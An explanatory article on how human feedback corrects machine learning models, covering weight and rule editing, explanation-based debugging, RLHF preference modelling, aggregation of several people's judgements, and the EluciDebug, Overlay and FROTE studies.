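# Human-in-the-loop control of machine learning systems: voting, user verification and adjusting model weights from feedback

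## How people's judgements can change a trained model

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples, instead of having a programmer write the rule. For a spam filter, the examples are old messages labelled "spam" or "not spam", and training adjusts numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The people who later use the filter usually have no say in those numbers, but a human-in-the-loop system regularly uses people's judgements to correct the model or decide what it may do. These people may be developers, specialists such as doctors, or lay users, who have no training in machine learning or in the field where the model is used.

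### A model as a weighted sum

The easiest model to correct by hand is a weighted sum. It uses a few features, which are properties of the input such as an applicant's income or the presence of a word in a message. The model multiplies each feature by a number, called the feature weight, and adds up the results. The total determines the output.

Suppose a lender's model has three features: income in tens of thousands, years in the current job, and number of outstanding loans. The weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, and the model approves anyone whose total is at least 2. An applicant who earns 30,000, has held the same job for four years and has two loans scores

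(1 × 3) + (0.5 × 4) + (−2 × 2) = 1,

which means a refusal. Someone at the lender thinks this too harsh on people with loans and resets the third weight to −1. The total is now 3 and the same applicant gets the money.

But the edited weight applies to every applicant. Someone with an income of 60,000, a brand-new job and four loans now scores 2 instead of −2 and is also approved. The person who edited the weight may never have considered such a case.

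In a decision rule, the parts to adjust are its conditions, each a single test. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Approve if Salary > 50k AND Age > 24", which has two conditions. A large neural network also has weights, but an enormous number of them, and most apply to features that training produced and that have no everyday name, so nobody can look through them for the one that counts too heavily against people with loans.

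### What people can judge

The easiest feedback to collect is on a model's outputs. People can mark an output as wrong, supply the right label, give it a thumbs up or pick the better of two answers, all without knowing anything about the model. But they cannot tell from the output alone when the model has reached a right answer for a bad reason. Teso and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a husky as a wolf because of the snow in the background, since the wolves in its training photographs mostly stood in snow. That classifier would label a real wolf in snow correctly, so a person who checks only outputs would find nothing to correct.

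Some systems also show people an explanation of why the model gave an output or what it relies on in general. For example, a system might highlight the words in a message that counted most towards the output. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of 15 studies on text and question-answering models, describes an early experiment of this kind. Crowdworkers looked at word scores for ten of a topic classifier's predictions and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training texts and retrained the model. The model did better on new text after each of three rounds.

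A system can show people explanations of single outputs or a description of what the model relies on overall, such as a full list of weights or a set of rules. Most of the studies in the survey used explanations of single outputs. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suspect that this is because overall descriptions of complex models are too coarse to reveal the less obvious faults. However, people have to read a great many explanations of single outputs, and Teso and colleagues add that an unrepresentative selection can make people think too highly of the model, even if every explanation in it is accurate.

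### From judgement to change

The most direct way to change a model is to edit the weight or condition itself, as the lender did. The model then uses the number the person enters, with no need for retraining (fitting the model again after feedback has changed its data, its weights or its training goal). An edit made with one case in mind applies to all cases, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni want such systems to recompute predictions and accuracy immediately and to let people undo their edits. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, point out that direct editing requires either a simple model or a user who understands a complicated one, and that people engage less when they have more control than they can handle.

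People may know which way a weight should change but not by how much. "Less harsh on people with loans" could mean −1 or −1.5, and the survey reports that lay people are not good at setting such quantities. One system it covers asked users only which words mattered for a category. It then raised each word's weight by 20% for that category and lowered it by 20% for the opposite one, an amount a developer had fixed in advance. The results were good, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni could find no reason for choosing 20%. Conditions are easier to adjust, because anyone can see what happens when "above 50,000" becomes "above 40,000".

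Switching a feature off is a blunter edit. In the loan model, this means setting a weight to zero, and in a neural network it can mean blocking a feature that the network has learned. The removal is exact, but retraining determines how the model does the same job with the remaining features. This method also only lets people remove things from a model, and the survey lists adding knowledge that a model never had among the field's unsolved problems.

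A third possibility is to change the training data rather than the model itself. People correct labels, delete words or add new examples, and the model is retrained. In the husky example, a user of CAIPI, a method that Teso and colleagues describe, marks the snow as irrelevant. The program then adds several copies of the photograph to the training set, with the snowy part randomised and the label "husky" unchanged, so that the snow in these copies no longer predicts the label. This works with any kind of model, but the user's correction becomes only a few examples among thousands and may not outweigh the others. A related technique instead adds a penalty to the training goal for using features the user marked as irrelevant. The more important those features are in the model's explanations, the larger the penalty.

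Ratings take the longest way round. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard mathematics. A person compares two answers, *a* and *b*, and says which is better. The method assumes that each answer has a reward *r*, and that the person prefers *a* with probability

exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))).

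If answer *a* has a reward *r* of 2 and another answer has a reward of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer *a* about 73% of the time. In this analysis, *r* is a weighted sum of features of the answer. A program estimates the weights that best account for people's choices across many comparisons. A second round of training then uses the estimated *r* as the reward signal, pushing the model towards answers that score highly. The people who made the comparisons never see the weights, and they cannot tell the program why they preferred *a*. If the answers they like also tend to be long, the program may give length a positive weight even though none of them asked for it.

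### Pooling several people's judgements

When more than one person gives feedback, somebody has to choose a rule for combining it into one change. The choice of rule can matter more than any single judgement. Suppose five people propose values of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 for the same weight. The mean is 0.48, more than twice what any of the first four proposed. The median, the middle value when the proposals are sorted, is 0.1. If the fifth person had proposed 20, the mean would be 4.08 and the median would still be 0.1.

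The statistician Francis Galton argued for the median because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too low or too high. (Four of the five people above would call 0.48 too high.) Galton (1907) took a crowd's estimates of the weight of a dressed ox and found a median of 1,207 pounds, against a true weight of 1,198. Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, lists jury damages and committee grants among the intended uses of the median, and its chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes Galton's complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

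Pearson also concedes that the median is the less precise of the two when the individual figures are careful measurements. The person who proposed 2.0 may be the only one of the five who has noticed something, and the median discards that information. Taking the median of each weight separately can also give odd results. If three people each want a different one of three features to count and the other two features to count for nothing, the median of every weight is zero and the pooled model uses none of them.

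An average also rewards exaggeration. A person who wants a weight of 0.5 and expects the others to say 0.1 gets the best result by asking for far more than 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that training on pooled comparisons has the same weakness, and that in the worst case a single labeller who misreports can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the labeller does this by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the labeller, cares about. They also show that with *k* labellers, any method under which no one ever gains by misreporting can end up with only 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction. This follows from a theorem about voting, which says that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Their own method estimates each person's weights separately,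 takes the median of each weight, and trains on a cautious estimate of the result. It nearly removes the incentive to misreport, and it gets close to the best outcome as the numbers of people and comparisons increase. Both results assume that the model can change each feature of its behaviour independently of the others, which may not be true of real models.

Some feedback comes as yes-or-no judgements or rankings rather than numbers. Yes-or-no judgements are usually combined by majority vote, which fails when most voters share the same mistake. Borda voting suits rankings of several options because it awards points by rank. Bridging favours options that win approval from people who usually disagree.

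### Correcting a fault that is not there

People who act on an explanation rely on its being true of the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour, and warns that an unfaithful one can hide the source of an error and misdirect the attempt to fix it. Teso and colleagues add that the "bug" a user sees may exist only in the explanation, in which case asking for a correction deceives the user and teaches the model nothing.

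Heat maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier can lead users to tell it to stop using a feature it already ignores. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some image classifiers to depend on an irrelevant mark, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, and others to ignore it. When they gave tagged images to the classifiers that ignored the tag, the heat maps still highlighted it. The similarity of these maps to the correct map for a tag-dependent model ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated images score close to 0.

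Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who did not know what flaw to look for did not conclusively reject the flawed versions, whichever type of explanation they had. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disputes this conclusion, with measurements showing that the explanations do carry a significant amount of information about such hidden flaws. Both results can hold, because a heat map may contain information that people cannot extract from it.

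Chat models can explain their answers in sentences, which are easier to read but may also misstate what influenced the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models by having other models predict their answers to slightly altered questions, with and without the explanation of the original answer. The explanations helped, removing 11–37% of prediction errors, but 5–15% of them were so misleading that all five predicting models got the altered case wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A user who objected to the first answer would have argued with the stated principle without addressing the actual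 influence, the sex of the pedestrians.

No single test would rule out such explanations, because the existing criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, as Shanklin and colleagues show. For example, a sorter might file a message under "work" if it contains either "invoice" or "payment". If a message contains both, an explanation that names only "invoice" passes one common test, because that word alone is enough to produce the output, but fails another, because deleting the word changes nothing. Failure on the second test is what would frustrate a user, who could switch "invoice" off and still see the message go to the same folder.

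A plain weighted sum avoids most of this because the weights shown are the ones the model uses. However, Teso and colleagues caution that a weight can be read as its feature's importance only when the features are independent of each other. For example, income and years in a job usually rise together, so training can divide the weight between them in more than one way.

### Testing the changed model

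An edit made to fix a particular case will nearly always look good on that case. To see how the changed model does on other cases, developers test it on held-out data, examples that they kept out of training. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) builds this test into its definition of debugging, where the value of a repair is the repaired model's accuracy on new examples. The test is useful in practice because of what Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe as "local decision pitfalls", in which a series of improvements to individual predictions adds up to a worse model.

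Tests on held-out data can also mislead. If the held-out photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, their wolves also stand in snow, and a correction that stops the classifier from using snow may lower its score. The benefit appears only on photographs from other collections. Some feedback is meant to change a model's decisions rather than make them more accurate. If a person thinks a lender should ignore age and the model is changed to do so, a test against the lender's past decisions will count every resulting difference as an error.

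Seven cases follow, from a message sorter whose word weights one user resets to a chat model that OpenAI trained partly on its users' ratings. They differ in what people judge, how many people judge it, and how many steps come between a judgement and a change to the model. Comparing them can show at which step people lose control. Experiments on the people who give the feedback come after the cases.

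## EluciDebug: one user changes the word weights of a message sorter

EluciDebug is a prototype mail program that sorts messages into folders and lets its user change how much each word counts. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) illustrate the need for this control with the example of an engineer called Alice, who wants mail from her colleague Bob to go to the sports folder if it mentions hockey and to the project folder if it is about their work. If she moves one of Bob's hockey messages to the sports folder, that move doesn't show whether the reason was hockey or Bob. More examples would make the reason clear, but the hockey season may be over before she has enough of them.

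### What people ask to change

The idea grew out of a pen-and-paper experiment. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, printed out emails from the account of an employee at the energy company Enron and gave them to 13 students with no background in computer science. Two learning programs had sorted the emails into four folders, such as "Resume" and "Personal". Each email came with an explanation: the rule that applied, a list of words that counted for and against the folder, or a similar email from the training data. The students could cross things out, draw circles or write whatever they liked.

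The students made 331 suggestions. Just over half (175) were to use different words, and 39 (12%) were to change how much a word counted. Another 34 were to read the text differently, for instance by treating two forms of a word as one. There were 17 suggestions to combine features, such as a first and a last name, and 14 to use relationships, such as filing a reply with the message it answers. Most of the other 52 concerned the learning method. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing methods could use about half of the suggestions. The students also made mistakes. They disagreed with the programs about 28% of the emails, and in roughly a fifth of those cases the program had chosen the same folder as the employee.

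Weights came up much more often when Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, showed them to people as bars. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, and 12 online workers taught it by judging 40 people each. A chart showed the five features that counted most in each prediction, and the workers could comment on it. They left 258 comments, of which about 45% contained too little to act on. The remaining 142 break down as follows:

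| What the comment was about | Number |
|---|---|
| Making a weight larger or smaller | 81 |
| Removing or adding a feature, or reversing its direction | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing several features | 12 |
| Combinations of features | 10 |
| How the model gets from weights to a decision | 6 |
| Changes in the explanations over time | 5 |

None of these comments changed the model, which learned only from the workers' labels, but they show what people would try to change if they could.

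The two studies probably differ because people respond to what they are shown. The word lists prompted 69% of the students' suggestions about weights. A text sorter can also always use another word, while a table of personal details has a fixed set of columns. Ghai and colleagues found that the typical comment on weights dealt with a single feature and gave only a direction ("marital status should be weighted somewhat less"). Such feedback calls for a control that lets users raise or lower one weight by feel and see the result immediately.

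Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues proposed this kind of exchange ten years earlier in *Explanatory Debugging* (2010). The program explains its output, and the user corrects the explanation. EluciDebug applies the idea to a sorter simple enough to show in full.

### How the sorter weighs words

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates from word counts how likely a message is to belong in each folder. For a message *d* and a folder *c*,

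Pr(*c* | *d*) = Pr(*c*) × Pr(*d* | *c*) / Pr(*d*).

Pr(*c*) is the folder's share of the training messages. Pr(*d* | *c*) is the product of the probabilities in that folder of all the words in the message, counting repeated words each time they occur. Pr(*d*) is the same for every folder and only makes the results add up to 1. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent.

The probability of a word *w* in folder *c* is

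Pr(*w* | *c*) = (*p* + *F*) / (the sum of *p* + *F* over all the words the program uses).

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. *p* is a smoothing term, normally 1, that acts like an extra occurrence of the word. Without it, a single word that had never appeared in a folder would make the whole product zero.

This calculation can be rewritten as a weighted sum. Comparing two folders by the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities turns the multiplication into addition, and each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities in the two folders.

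Suppose the program sorts messages into hockey and baseball, has the same number of training messages for each, and uses only four words. The last column shows the effect of an edit described below.

| Word | Count in hockey | Count in baseball | Probability in baseball | Probability in hockey | Probability in hockey after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goalie | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ice | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.313 |
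| season | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| pitcher | 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.063 |

A new message reads "Our goalie had a great season". Its hockey score is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, and its baseball score is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The program files it under baseball with 56% confidence.

### Dragging a bar

When the user selects this message, EluciDebug shows the words behind the prediction in a word cloud. Each word has the colour of the folder it makes more likely, and its size depends on the ratio between its two probabilities, so "season" (0.5 to 0.2) is larger than "goalie" (0.2 to 0.1). Below the cloud, a chart shows how many messages each folder holds, because the formula also uses these counts. A separate panel lists every word the program uses, with one bar per folder. The user can add words, remove them or drag a bar up or down.

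The user knows that "goalie" is a hockey word and drags its hockey bar up. The program turns the new height into a larger *p*. If *p* goes from 1 to 7, the word's probability in hockey becomes (7 + 1) / 16 = 0.5. The message's hockey score is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.031 and its baseball score is still 0.025, so the program moves it to the hockey folder with 56% confidence.

As the user labels more messages, *F* grows, so the user's edit would have less and less effect if it stayed at seven imaginary occurrences. EluciDebug therefore recalculates *p* after each new label to keep the ratio of *p* to *F* the same.

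The edit also changed the probabilities of words that the user never touched. A folder's word probabilities must add up to 1, so raising "goalie" lowers "ice" and "season" in hockey. Before the edit, the program filed the message "The ice was soft all season" under hockey with 67% confidence. Afterwards, the message has a 44% probability of being about hockey, so the program files it under baseball. Once *p* is above 7, dragging the bar further makes even the message about the goalie less likely to count as hockey, because "season" loses more than "goalie" gains. With more words and messages, one edit would have smaller side effects, but the formula always produces some.

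EluciDebug recalculates all its predictions after every action, so the user can see the effects at once. It puts a grey background behind messages whose predicted folder has just changed and marks rising and falling confidence with green and red arrows. The user can reverse any number of changes to the words with an undo button.

### The reasons for the design

Kulesza and colleagues base this design on seven principles, three about explaining the model and four about correcting it. An explanation should be sound, which means it should not make the model look simpler than it is. Earlier studies had found that people who understood a system better also controlled it better, and that people distrusted the least sound explanations. An explanation should also be complete, because people understood a system best when they saw all the information it used. Finally, it should not overwhelm people,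 or they will stop reading.

These aims conflict when a model uses 10,000 words. EluciDebug avoids this conflict by using a smaller model, which starts with the ten words that best separate the folders. In earlier tests, 50 words gave no better accuracy than ten.

To support correction, an explanation should be something people can act on, because they ignore explanations that seem to bring them no benefit. In EluciDebug, users change the weights by adjusting the same bars that display them. Changes should be reversible, since people may make the predictions worse and are more willing to experiment if they can go back. The program should always apply users' feedback, because a study of learning thermostats found that people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to be disregarded. The program should also show even small effects, since one edit may not move any message to another folder and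 people need some sign that it did anything.

### What half an hour of editing achieved

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and asked them to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible in 30 minutes. The messages came from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball. The program started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled messages. Forty participants used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only label messages.

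The table gives averages per participant. F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | – |
| Words removed | 8.2 | – |
| Adjustments to a word's importance | 18.3 | – |
| F1 of the program they worked on | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 when refitted with all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
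| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The claim that corrections were "up to twice as efficient" refers to the improvement per action. Each label or edit raised F1 by an average of 0.34% in the EluciDebug group and 0.16% in the other group. But the EluciDebug group took fewer actions, so by the end of the half-hour the groups' accuracy differed by much less than a factor of two.

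During the session, the labels-only group's program used just ten words, which it chose afresh after every label, while the EluciDebug participants had about 36 words by the end. Many text classifiers use all the words they find, so Kulesza and colleagues refitted everyone's classifier that way, using only the labels and ignoring every edit to a word. This reversed the result, putting the labels-only group ahead, 0.94 to 0.87. The EluciDebug group's 47 labels alone produced a slightly better classifier (0.87) than the one the group had spent half an hour editing (0.85).

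This is a serious limit on the case for editing weights, at least where accuracy is all that matters and labelling is quick. But the labels-only group needed almost four times as many labels to get ahead. At equal numbers of actions it never did better than the EluciDebug group, with either set of words. Editing words is thus most useful at the start, before there is much to learn from, and Alice is in that position with Bob's hockey messages. (Whether feedback on explanations beats extra labels more generally is a question for the later experiments on the people who give it.)

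The 52% gain in understanding may partly reflect help that only the EluciDebug group had during the test. After the session, participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis that an imaginary program had supposedly learned from. They had to say where it would put 12 new messages and why, and a researcher graded only the reasons. Only the EluciDebug group also received a word panel for this program. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious connection to either sport, which the panel listed. On these words, the EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8. On the effect of folder size, which the panel did not cover, the averages were 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, and most people in both groups got every question wrong.

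So the participants had learned to read the panel, as EluciDebug requires, but most had not understood the other half of the formula. Those with a better understanding tended to build better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The participants liked having the controls. They rated their version 4.8 out of 6 for helpfulness, while the other group rated theirs 4.3, and they showed no sign of finding the task more work.

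The experiment did not test Alice's situation directly. All participants had the same two topics, and each message had a known right answer, whereas Alice organizes her folders by her own logic. EluciDebug also has only one user, who bears the consequences of a bad edit and can undo it, while a bad edit by lay users changing the weights of a loan model would affect the applicants.

### Fixes that add up to a worse model

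The message about soft ice went to the wrong folder because of a sensible correction to another message. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether such corrections help or hurt overall. They gave 25 people with some training in machine learning a model each, trained on 400 film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. The participants went through 56 words one at a time and decided whether the model should keep or drop each. For every word, the screen showed ten examples of its use and the model's F1 score on another 100 reviews with and without the word. The program retrained the model whenever a participant dropped a word.

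On those 100 reviews, the average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807, and the participants watched this improvement on their screens. The improvement did not carry over to 2,500 held-out reviews, where the average F1 fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a drop small enough to be chance (p = 0.23).

Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations of users' edits, varying the data, learning methods and settings. The simulated users followed the F1 score, the emotional tone of the words or a mixture of both, but none of these strategies produced a reliable gain on average. The edits helped a little when there were 500 examples to learn from and check against, but hurt when there were 5,000.

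This conflicts with the EluciDebug results less than it seems to. EluciDebug's users started with only ten labelled messages, when a person's knowledge of hockey helps a lot, and their edits did worse than labels alone once there were enough labels. The film-review study was also a harder test of editing in some ways, because participants could not add words or adjust weights, saw no explanation of how the model worked, and could remove at most 56 of about 6,460 features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their findings may not extend to other tasks. They also criticise EluciDebug for having no separate set of messages for checking progress, which leaves users unable to notice when their edits suit only the messages at hand.

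The usual reply is that people should see how an edit affects all cases. Wu and colleagues themselves recommend giving users a fuller picture of the model before inviting them to change it. *Orbit* (2024), a tool for designing ranking systems that balance several goals, shows results both for single examples and overall, with the stated aim of avoiding this pitfall. Kulesza and colleagues' 2010 prototype, a program for labelling interview transcripts, already showed how many passages each rule could affect. In EluciDebug, the message about soft ice would turn grey as soon as the user let go of the "goalie" bar.

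However, the participants in the film-review study did see an overall score at every step. They mostly went by the tone of the word anyway, and rated the score's importance at 1.96 out of 5. When they did follow the score, they were repeatedly fitting the model to the same 100 reviews. A list of changed predictions shows how widely an edit took effect, but not whether the edit was a good one. If 40 unlabelled messages turn grey, the user has to open some of them to find out. A useful check therefore needs labelled examples that the user is not tuning the model to. Wu and colleagues suggest a reusable holdout, which allows repeated testing on the same examples while limiting how far people can overfit to them.

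They also suggest treating users' edits as uncertain evidence that the program can partly override. This might protect the model from a bad edit, but it violates the principle that the program should always honour feedback. Alice might drag the bar for "hockey" and see no change, and the thermostat study suggests that people stop trying when their adjustments seem to have no effect.

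## Rule editing: users change the conditions under which a model decides

When the EluciDebug user raised the weight of "goalie", a message about soft ice ended up in the wrong folder. The effects of editing a condition have clearer limits. If a lender changes "age above 30" to "age above 26", the edit affects applicants aged 27 to 30, and the lender can count them beforehand. Teso and colleagues see it as an important advantage of rules that one edit covers many cases and has clearer consequences than changing a feature's importance.

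Users can still find it hard to choose a threshold. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, asked 14 people at a university to write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Help with thresholds was one of their most frequent requests. One participant wanted to include age in the income rule but said, "I don't know what's the cutoff".

### Summarising a model as rules

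A rule joins conditions such as "income > 50,000" with AND and attaches a decision to them. Few models use such rules internally, so a separate program has to derive rules that describe what the model does.

Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, use a program called BRCG (Boolean Rules via Column Generation). It takes a set of examples with the model's decision on each and searches for a few short rules that reproduce those decisions. BRCG can also learn rules directly from data. From the records of a bank's telephone campaign, it produced two rules for who would take out a deposit:

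- the last call lasted more than 280 seconds AND an employment index was at most −3
- the previous campaign succeeded with this customer AND the number of employees was at most 5,076.2

Rule editing works best when the editor understands what the features mean. A bank manager, for example, may have an opinion about the length of the call, but probably not about the figure of 5,076.2.

Rules this short also get some cases wrong. BRCG's accuracy was 90% on the bank data and 98–99% on three other datasets. Daly and colleagues therefore use the rules only to collect feedback and leave most decisions to the model.

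### A layer over the unchanged model

Overlay, a method by Daly and colleagues, tests whether the model refused an applicant because of age by rerunning the model with a higher age. The simplest way to apply an edited rule, a filter that approves everyone who meets it, would also approve applicants the model had refused for other reasons.

Suppose a lender's model gives 3 points to applicants over 30, adds 1 point per 10,000 of income, subtracts 2 points per outstanding loan and approves anyone with at least 8 points. BRCG summarises it as "approve if age > 30 AND income > 50,000". This is right for most applicants, but it leaves out loans. A user now changes 30 to 26. For each new application, Overlay does the following:

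1. It gets the model's decision as usual.
2. It checks whether the applicant meets the old rule or the edited one. If neither applies, the model's decision stands.
3. If the model's decision differs from what the edited rule requires, Overlay changes the application to cancel out the difference between the two rules. For a 28-year-old, it sets the age to 31, just above the old limit.
4. It gives the changed application to the model and uses the new decision.

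This is the "soft" setting. In the "hard" setting, Overlay skips the model's second opinion and does what the edited rule says. The model had refused all four of these applicants, who each earn 60,000:

| Applicant | Points | Points after Overlay's change | Soft setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, 28, no loans | 6 | 9 | approve | approve |
| Emil, 28, one loan | 4 | 7 | refuse | approve |
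| Farah, 24, no loans | 6 | no change | refuse | refuse |
| Goran, 35, one loan | 7 | no change | refuse | approve |

Dana was refused only because of her age, so she gets the loan after the edit. Emil would have been refused even at 31 because of his outstanding loan. Farah is still too young to qualify.

Daly and colleagues intend the hard setting for requirements that allow no exceptions, such as regulations. Goran's case shows a drawback. He was already over 30, so lowering the age limit should make no difference to him. But he meets both conditions of the edited rule, and the hard setting enforces that rule as written, with no condition about loans. The user meant only to lower the age limit but also switched off the loan check for everyone the rule covers.

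Users can also add or delete a condition, reverse a comparison or change the decision. If they tighten a rule, Overlay works in the opposite direction. For example, if they raise the age limit from 26 to 30, Overlay treats applicants aged 27 to 30 as 25-year-olds.

### New training examples that obey the rule

Daly and colleagues call their method a "patch" because the underlying model never learns the new policy. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which Daly co-authored, changes the training data so that the model itself learns the edit.

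Retraining on the old data would not help, since the lender refused most applicants aged 27 to 30 under the old policy. FROTE first corrects the labels of old examples that contradict the edited rule, if the user allows it. It then creates new applicants, each at a random point between a real applicant who meets the rule and one of the five most similar applicants who also meet it. For example, it might combine a 27-year-old earning 60,000 and a 29-year-old earning 80,000 into a 28-year-old earning 70,000, with the label "approved".

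When hardly anyone in the data meets the rule, FROTE drops a condition to find enough real applicants to base the invented ones on, but the invented applicants still meet the full rule.

FROTE adds the new examples in batches, retrains the model after each batch, and keeps a batch only if the model's score improves. The score gives equal weight to agreement with the rule and F1 on the cases the rule does not cover. In the experiments, FROTE could repeat this up to 200 times and add up to half as many examples as the dataset already had.

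Overlay puts edits into effect much faster, starting with the next application. However, it may have to run the model twice for one decision, and Alkan and colleagues warn that this delay could matter in finance or spam filtering. Overlay's edits are also easier to undo, because deleting the stored rule restores the old behaviour exactly. A model retrained with FROTE has no separate rule to delete, so undoing an edit means returning to an earlier copy or training again. Alkan and colleagues recommend storing the original data, the rules and the new dataset so others can trace what changed.

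The two methods also differ in how they handle old data that contradict the edit. Overlay leaves the contradiction in place, so the model relearns the old policy at its next routine retraining and the stored rule has to keep correcting it. With FROTE, someone has to decide whether to relabel the contradictory examples, drop them or leave them in. Relabelling may be impossible where records must not be changed, and the other two options gave more variable results. Adding too many invented examples also harms the model's other decisions enough to outweigh the benefit.

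Both papers suggest using a patch in the short term and building the change into the model later. A lender could then apply a new age limit on the day it takes effect. Patches should not accumulate, though, because a model with dozens of them becomes hard to maintain.

### When two users' rules contradict each other

Suppose one user's rule is "approve if age > 26 AND income > 50,000", and a colleague's is "refuse if outstanding loans > 2". Each rule is reasonable, but they conflict for a 28-year-old applicant who earns 60,000 and has three loans.

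Daly and colleagues assume this does not happen, but say a full system would have to show users which other rules their edit affects. Without such a check, the decision could depend on the order in which Overlay tries the stored rules.

Alkan and colleagues list three ways to settle the matter before retraining:

- Remove the overlap from both rules. The model then decides these cases from the old data and the surrounding examples, and neither user's rule applies to them.
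- Write a separate rule for the overlap that mixes the two decisions. With equal weights, FROTE labels about half of the invented applicants "approved" and the rest "refused".
- Ask the two users to agree.

Mixing works less well for rules than for feature weights, because the average of two weights is a usable weight, but a loan must be either approved or rejected. A model trained on a 50:50 mixture will tend to rate approval and rejection as about equally likely in these cases, so small differences between applicants may decide them.

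Neither paper tested any of these solutions, because the experiments used only rules that did not contradict each other. For some datasets, Alkan and colleagues could not find 15 or 20 compatible rules in a pool of 500. Those rules had been randomly altered, and people in the same office would presumably agree more often, but each added rule increases the risk of contradiction.

A mixture can also express doubt about a single rule, as Wu and colleagues suggested doing by treating users' edits as uncertain evidence. Alkan and colleagues tested this with rules that were wrong, in that the test cases still followed the old pattern. On mushroom data, accuracy on the cases covered by the rule rose by 0.25 when FROTE treated the rule as 80% certain and by 0.17 when it followed the rule completely. On breast-cancer data, it made almost no difference. The user would have to supply the percentage,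 and Teso and colleagues note that experts can find such probabilities hard to give.

### Experiments with simulated users

No real person edited a rule in either paper's experiments. Daly and colleagues used four datasets with between 569 and 45,211 examples: tic-tac-toe positions, banknotes, breast-cancer cases and the bank's telephone campaign. For each dataset, the simulated user was a set of rules that BRCG had learned from all the examples. Whenever these rules differed from the explanation of the model's decision, Overlay stored the simulated user's rule as an edit. The test was easier for Overlay because the simulated user's rules had been learned partly from the held-out examples.

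In the first experiment, the model started with 20% of the data and was retrained as more arrived. The soft setting improved its accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than the hard setting. Tic-tac-toe was the exception, because a few exact rules determine who has won. In the second experiment, Overlay's model was trained on only the initial 20% of the data, while a competing model kept being retrained on new data. The competing model became more accurate on tic-tac-toe after one retraining, but the two differed little on banknotes.

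The third experiment compared rules with labels. Both methods started with a model trained on 2% of the data and received feedback on ten examples at a time. One retrained the model with the correct labels, and the other, Overlay, used the simulated user's rules. Retraining soon beat Overlay's soft setting, but the hard setting beat retraining. Daly and colleagues conclude that a rule can do more than a label. However, the rules drew on the whole dataset, while each label contained information about one example.

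Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight datasets with three kinds of model. They simulated user edits by randomly altering rules that BRCG had extracted from a model, such as by reversing a comparison or changing a value. Adding FROTE's synthetic examples improved on relabelling alone for every dataset and kind of model. The examples helped most when the training data contained no cases covered by the rules. In one of the strongest results, on wine ratings, agreement with the rules rose by 0.35 on average, while F1 on cases the rules didn't cover fell by 0.02.

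They also compared FROTE with Overlay on three datasets, using three rules at a time. The table shows the average change in a score that combines agreement with the rules and F1 on all other cases. The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

| Dataset | Overlay, soft | Overlay, hard | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Mushrooms | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
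| Incomes | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |

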